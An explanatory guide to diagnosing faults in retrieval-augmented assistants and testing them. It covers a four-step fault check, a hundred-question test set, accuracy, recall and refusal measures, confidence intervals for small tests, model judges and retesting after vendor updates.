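Wrong answers often result from faults that occur before the answering model runs. In *From Logs to Faults* (2026), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues examined 1,500 answers from five open-source RAG systems. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71 per cent involved such a fault, for example a bad rewrite of the question or a failed search. Changing the model's instructions would probably have done little to correct those answers.

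A right answer can also hide a fault. In 202 of the 551 cases with at least one faulty stage, the answer was still correct. In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks what "GDPR" stands for. The search misses the definition, and the model answers from its training. The same fault would matter if the employee had asked about the company's own procedures. (Other language models labelled the faults, and nobody checked the test labels by hand, so these shares are approximate.)

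Four checks will usually locate the fault:

1. Read the text that the software extracted from the file.
2. Look for a chunk that contains the answer.
3. See whether the search returned that chunk.
4. Give the model the right passage by hand and ask again.

Suppose the college's assistant answers "12 weeks" to the employee with 18 months' service. The tester first checks the extracted text of the amendment. It reads "In section 14.2, replace 12 with 16", so the parser worked. If the amendment were a bare scan, there would be no text, which would explain the wrong answer, and the tester could stop here. Next, the tester checks the chunks and finds the amendment in one and the whole leave table in another, under the heading "14.2". Without that heading, the model couldn't connect the amendment to the table.

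The tester finds the fault at the third check. The search returned the table and the sentence about contacting Human Resources, but not the amendment, which never mentions leave. Finally, the tester pastes the table and the amendment into a new conversation, and the model answers "16 weeks". The college should therefore rewrite the amendment so that it names the leave, then ask the original question again.

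The fourth check is useful even when the third has found a fault, because the same answer can have two causes. In an example from Naveed and colleagues, also about parental leave, a chatbot replies that the documents don't state how many days new employees get. The developer suspects the search, but according to the logs, the model received the right chunk and ignored it.

Leung and colleagues used this kind of diagnosis to improve their system, which at first answered 73.3 per cent of 3,108 questions correctly. Cutting the documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the model raised the figure to 82.8 per cent.

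| Stage that caused the error | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Answering model | 272 | 288 |

The model's own errors rose slightly, perhaps because some questions that used to fail earlier now reached the model and failed there.

The totals are more trustworthy than the breakdown by cause, because software assigned the causes. When people reviewed 406 answers the software had marked wrong, they confirmed 93 per cent, but they agreed with it on which stage was responsible only 58 per cent of the time. The software tended to attribute errors to the model when people attributed them to the search. People didn't review answers the software had marked correct, so the review can't show how many errors it missed.

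Naveed and colleagues' newer tool, RAGLog, works from a system's logs and costs about half a cent per question. For wrong answers with a fault, it identified the earliest faulty stage 78 per cent of the time, judged against the model-made labels. It raised a false alarm on about 14 per cent of the runs without faults. RAGLog doesn't examine parsing or chunking, so if a scan had no text, it would probably report the problem as a search fault.

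### What developers and users can check

| Check | Developer | User of a finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | Can read the parser's output if the tool provides it | Can ask for an exact quotation, which the model may tidy up |
| Chunks | Can list them if the tool allows it | Can't see them |
| Search results | Can often log every passage returned | Usually sees only the passages cited |
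| Right passage by hand | Can repeat the question with the same model and settings | Can paste the passage into the chat |

OpenAI's guide to its older developer tools explained how developers could retrieve the text of the chunks used for a past answer. It advised them to inspect those chunks before adjusting the search settings. But even developers can't always see the search results directly. Naveed and colleagues studied five systems, two of which search internally, so they had to reconstruct those two systems' results from what the reranker received.

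Users can sometimes locate a fault by repeating a question with fewer files. In Gemini Notebook, the employee could select only the handbook and the amendment and ask again. If the answer changes from 12 to 16, the software can read both files and the model can combine them, so the error probably came from searching the whole library. If the answer stays at 12, the fault could be at any stage. A GPT's builder can try something similar by putting the two files in a separate ChatGPT project, although the project may process them differently.

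### Writing a hundred questions

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a test set that the telecoms company Orange built for its own assistant. Employees received pages in random order, each up to 1,000 words long, from 479 company documents. They wrote up to five questions per page, each with the right answer, and marked the words that supported it. The set has 96 questions, including 15 that the documents couldn't answer.

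Writing questions from randomly chosen pages keeps people from testing only the policies they know well. But someone who writes a question with the page open will tend to borrow its wording and will seldom ask anything that needs a second document. The college could add questions from staff emails and from people who haven't read the handbook.

| Kind of question | Number | Example | What a failure suggests |
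|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 20 | Where do I send form HR-27? | The assistant didn't search, or keyword matching failed |
| Paraphrase | 15 | How long can I stay home with a new baby? | The search can't match "family leave" by meaning |
| Table | 15 | How much family leave do I get after three years? | The parser mixed up rows, or a cut separated them from their headings |
| Scan | 10 | A fact that appears only in a scanned letter | The file has no readable text |
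| Several documents | 15 | Which policies mention contractors? | Too few passages reached the model |
| Outdated version | 10 | How much parental leave do I get after 18 months? | The search missed the amendment, or the model ignored it |
| Unanswerable | 15 | How long is a sabbatical? | The model answers without support |

Each question needs an expected answer, a list of the passages that support it, and the date someone last checked both. Answer keys can be wrong. Naveed and colleagues replaced 36 questions from two public collections after two models classified the official answers as unsupported by the source documents.

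Once the college has rewritten a document because the assistant failed a question, that question is no longer a fair test of the rest of the library. Naveed and colleagues used 50 questions from each collection for development and a separate 100 for testing. The college could likewise write 30 extra questions for trying out fixes and keep the main hundred for testing.

### Four measures

Suppose the assistant answers 80 of the 85 answerable questions, 72 of them correctly, and declines the other 5. It also answers 3 of the 15 unanswerable questions. Answering all 85 answerable questions requires 110 passages in total.

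| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 10 | Share of the needed passages among the first ten search results | 93 of 110, or 85% |
| Answer accuracy | Share of the answerable questions answered correctly | 72 of 85, or 85% |
| Support rate | Share of the answers given in which every claim follows from the text the model received | 76 of 83, or 92% |
| False-refusal rate | Share of the answerable questions that the assistant declined | 5 of 85, or 6% |

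The assistant gave 76 supported answers but 72 correct ones. If all the correct answers were supported, at least four others accurately repeated outdated or incomplete text. The three invented answers to unanswerable questions need to be reported separately because they don't affect answer accuracy as defined here.

When measuring recall, the tester should check whether the search found the words that support the answer, because finding the right document isn't enough. Brabant calculated the share of those words that appeared in the first five results. This share correlated at 0.35 with people's scores for the answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.05 for a measure that only required the right document.

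For longer answers, the tester can list the facts that a complete answer must contain. Hildebrand and colleagues did this with required phrases and gave partial credit when some were missing. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger evaluation that also judges completeness against lists of key facts, and separately checks whether the cited documents support each sentence.

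Judged on accuracy alone, a risky assistant can look as good as a careful one. With embedding search on the Google questions, all three models tested by von Däniken and colleagues got about 24 per cent right. But when the search missed the needed passage, one model declined to answer only 4 per cent of the time, while the others declined 38 and 51 per cent of the time. That first model would be a poor choice for questions about leave. The researchers also found that labelling search results is more informative than labelling answers as right or wrong for estimating how well a model follows the rule of answering only when the search succeeds.

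### How much a small test can show

If the assistant makes 5 errors on 100 questions, its measured error rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 per cent. The same test would produce 5 or fewer errors only 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 11.3 per cent, and 5 or more errors only 2.5 per cent of the time if it were 1.6 per cent. True rates between these two are reasonably compatible with the result.

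An assistant with a perfect score may still make errors. If its true error rate is 3 per cent, its chance of answering all 100 questions correctly is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A perfect score therefore rules out rates much above 3 per cent, but not a rate of 3 per cent, which would mean 30 wrong answers in every 1,000. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the college would need about 300 questions without an error. If the assistant answers ten questions about scans correctly, its error rate on scans could still be about 26 per cent.

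These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of what people ask. The mix above deliberately includes many hard cases, so the overall score may be lower than everyday accuracy. If lookups make up 80 per cent of real questions, and the assistant answers 95 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the rest correctly, its everyday accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent.

Asking each of 100 questions three times shows whether the answers vary, but it tests less than asking 300 different questions would. The assistant will probably get a question about a missing amendment wrong all three times for the same reason.

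Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose the software prepares the needed text correctly for 95 per cent of questions, the search finds it for 90 per cent of those, and the model then answers 95 per cent of those correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, 950 pass the first stage, 855 the second and 812 the third, so the system answers about 81 per cent correctly. A perfect model would raise this only to 85.5 per cent, while a perfect search would raise it to about 90.

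Each rate has to be measured on the questions that passed the previous stage. Multiplying averages from separate tests can give a wrong overall rate, because the same messy files may cause failures at several stages.

The product also leaves out correct answers given when the search missed the marked passage. Based on von Däniken and colleagues' figures, these made up more than a third of Qwen3.5's correct answers to the Google questions with hybrid search. The model may have drawn them from its training or from another passage.

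### Using a model as the marker

One person can mark 100 answers in an afternoon, but repeating this after every change is tedious. Many developers therefore have a language model mark the answers, which works best when the model is also given the correct ones. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three human experts on 1,994 answers from RAG systems. Half of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

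The researchers warn against relying on correlation alone, because a judge that marks every answer slightly too harshly can rank the answers almost perfectly and still give the wrong scores. So they also used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa between the experts was 0.80.

Checking short factual answers may not require a model. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compared simple matching rules with a model judge on 10,890 numbers, dates, names and lists, and the resulting accuracy differed by less than one percentage point for every type of answer. The college could have a spreadsheet check for "16 weeks" and use a model judge only for the longer explanations.

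Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, asked people and GPT-4o to label citations as giving full, partial or no support. Their labels matched 56 per cent of the time when people worked without seeing GPT-4o's label, and 72 per cent when they saw it first. In the first condition, people marked 35 per cent of citations as giving no support, while GPT-4o marked 18 per cent. A college that used a model like this as its judge could overestimate how often its assistant's citations support its claims.

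The people may have been wrong in some of these cases. Another person reassessed 537 of the labels and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first human markers. On a simpler task in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three newer judge models did better, agreeing with people on 80 to 95 per cent of claims.

Model judges can misread refusals too. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with a person's on 100 answers to unanswerable questions, and the two agreed on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the model counted a refusal where the person saw none, so it could have missed replies that decline and then answer anyway.

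Ready-made measures, such as those in the widely used software library RAGAS, can score answers without a correct answer to compare them with. Its "faithfulness" score measures how much of an answer the retrieved text supports. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), this score's correlation with each of two experts' ratings of 50 answers was above 0.77, while the experts' correlation with each other was 0.96. *ragR* (2026) compared average scores from similar measures with people's average scores and found them within 0.09 of each other in ten of twelve comparisons. But averages can hide mistakes on individual answers. In one comparison, the faithfulness averages differed by 0.084, but the typical gap on a single answer was 0.155.

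At Orange, Brabant found that faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with people's ratings of answer quality. This is compatible with the other results, because people were also judging whether the answers were right. A faithfulness score can therefore substitute for the support rate, but not for answer accuracy.

A judge that did well elsewhere may do badly on the college's questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that their rankings shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Some gave the same verdict each time but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that, with a fairer human baseline, people were better overall than models at judging text about software, although some models had seemed to match or outperform them.

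Checking a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand can correct its error count. Suppose the judge passes 90 answers and fails 10. A person finds that 3 of the 10 failed answers were fine, and that 2 of 30 randomly chosen passes were wrong. That leaves 7 errors among the failed answers and an estimated 90 × 2/30 = 6 among the passes, for a total of 13 rather than 10. This estimate is rough because only 30 passes were checked, but it is better than ignoring the judge's mistakes. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) made a similar correction using 200 hand-checked answers, which raised its estimated hallucination rate from 33.1 to 34.8 per cent.

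### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies to one combination of model, software, settings and files. The vendor can change the model or software without asking, and users may notice only when the assistant starts getting familiar questions wrong.

In February 2026, several users reported such a decline in NotebookLM, as Gemini Notebook was then called. In *Critical Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, they blamed a switch to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model. One user with about 300 sources asked for the conclusions of one article. The assistant replied that the information was missing, then named people from the table footnotes as the article's authors. It answered correctly when the user selected only that source. Another user reported the same problem with a book of essays.

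A later reply in the thread announced a fix, and both users confirmed that their questions worked again. None of the users had measured error rates before and after, so these few complaints can't show how widespread the problem was or whether the new model caused it. The assistant answered successfully from single sources, which suggests the problem was in searching across the whole notebook.

A saved test set would have let these users compare answers before and after. The college should rerun its own set after a model update, a change of settings or a major change to its files, and certainly after moving a custom GPT to a plugin. It should also rerun ten of the most important questions every month, because vendors don't always announce changes. Each set of results should include the date, the name of the model if the product shows it, and the full answers.

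Error totals don't show which answers changed. If errors rise from 5 to 10, the college might find that 7 answers have become wrong and 2 have become right. A split at least that uneven among nine changed answers would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence of a general decline. But if one of the 7 is the leave question, the college should correct that answer before more staff rely on it, whether or not the assistant has got worse overall.
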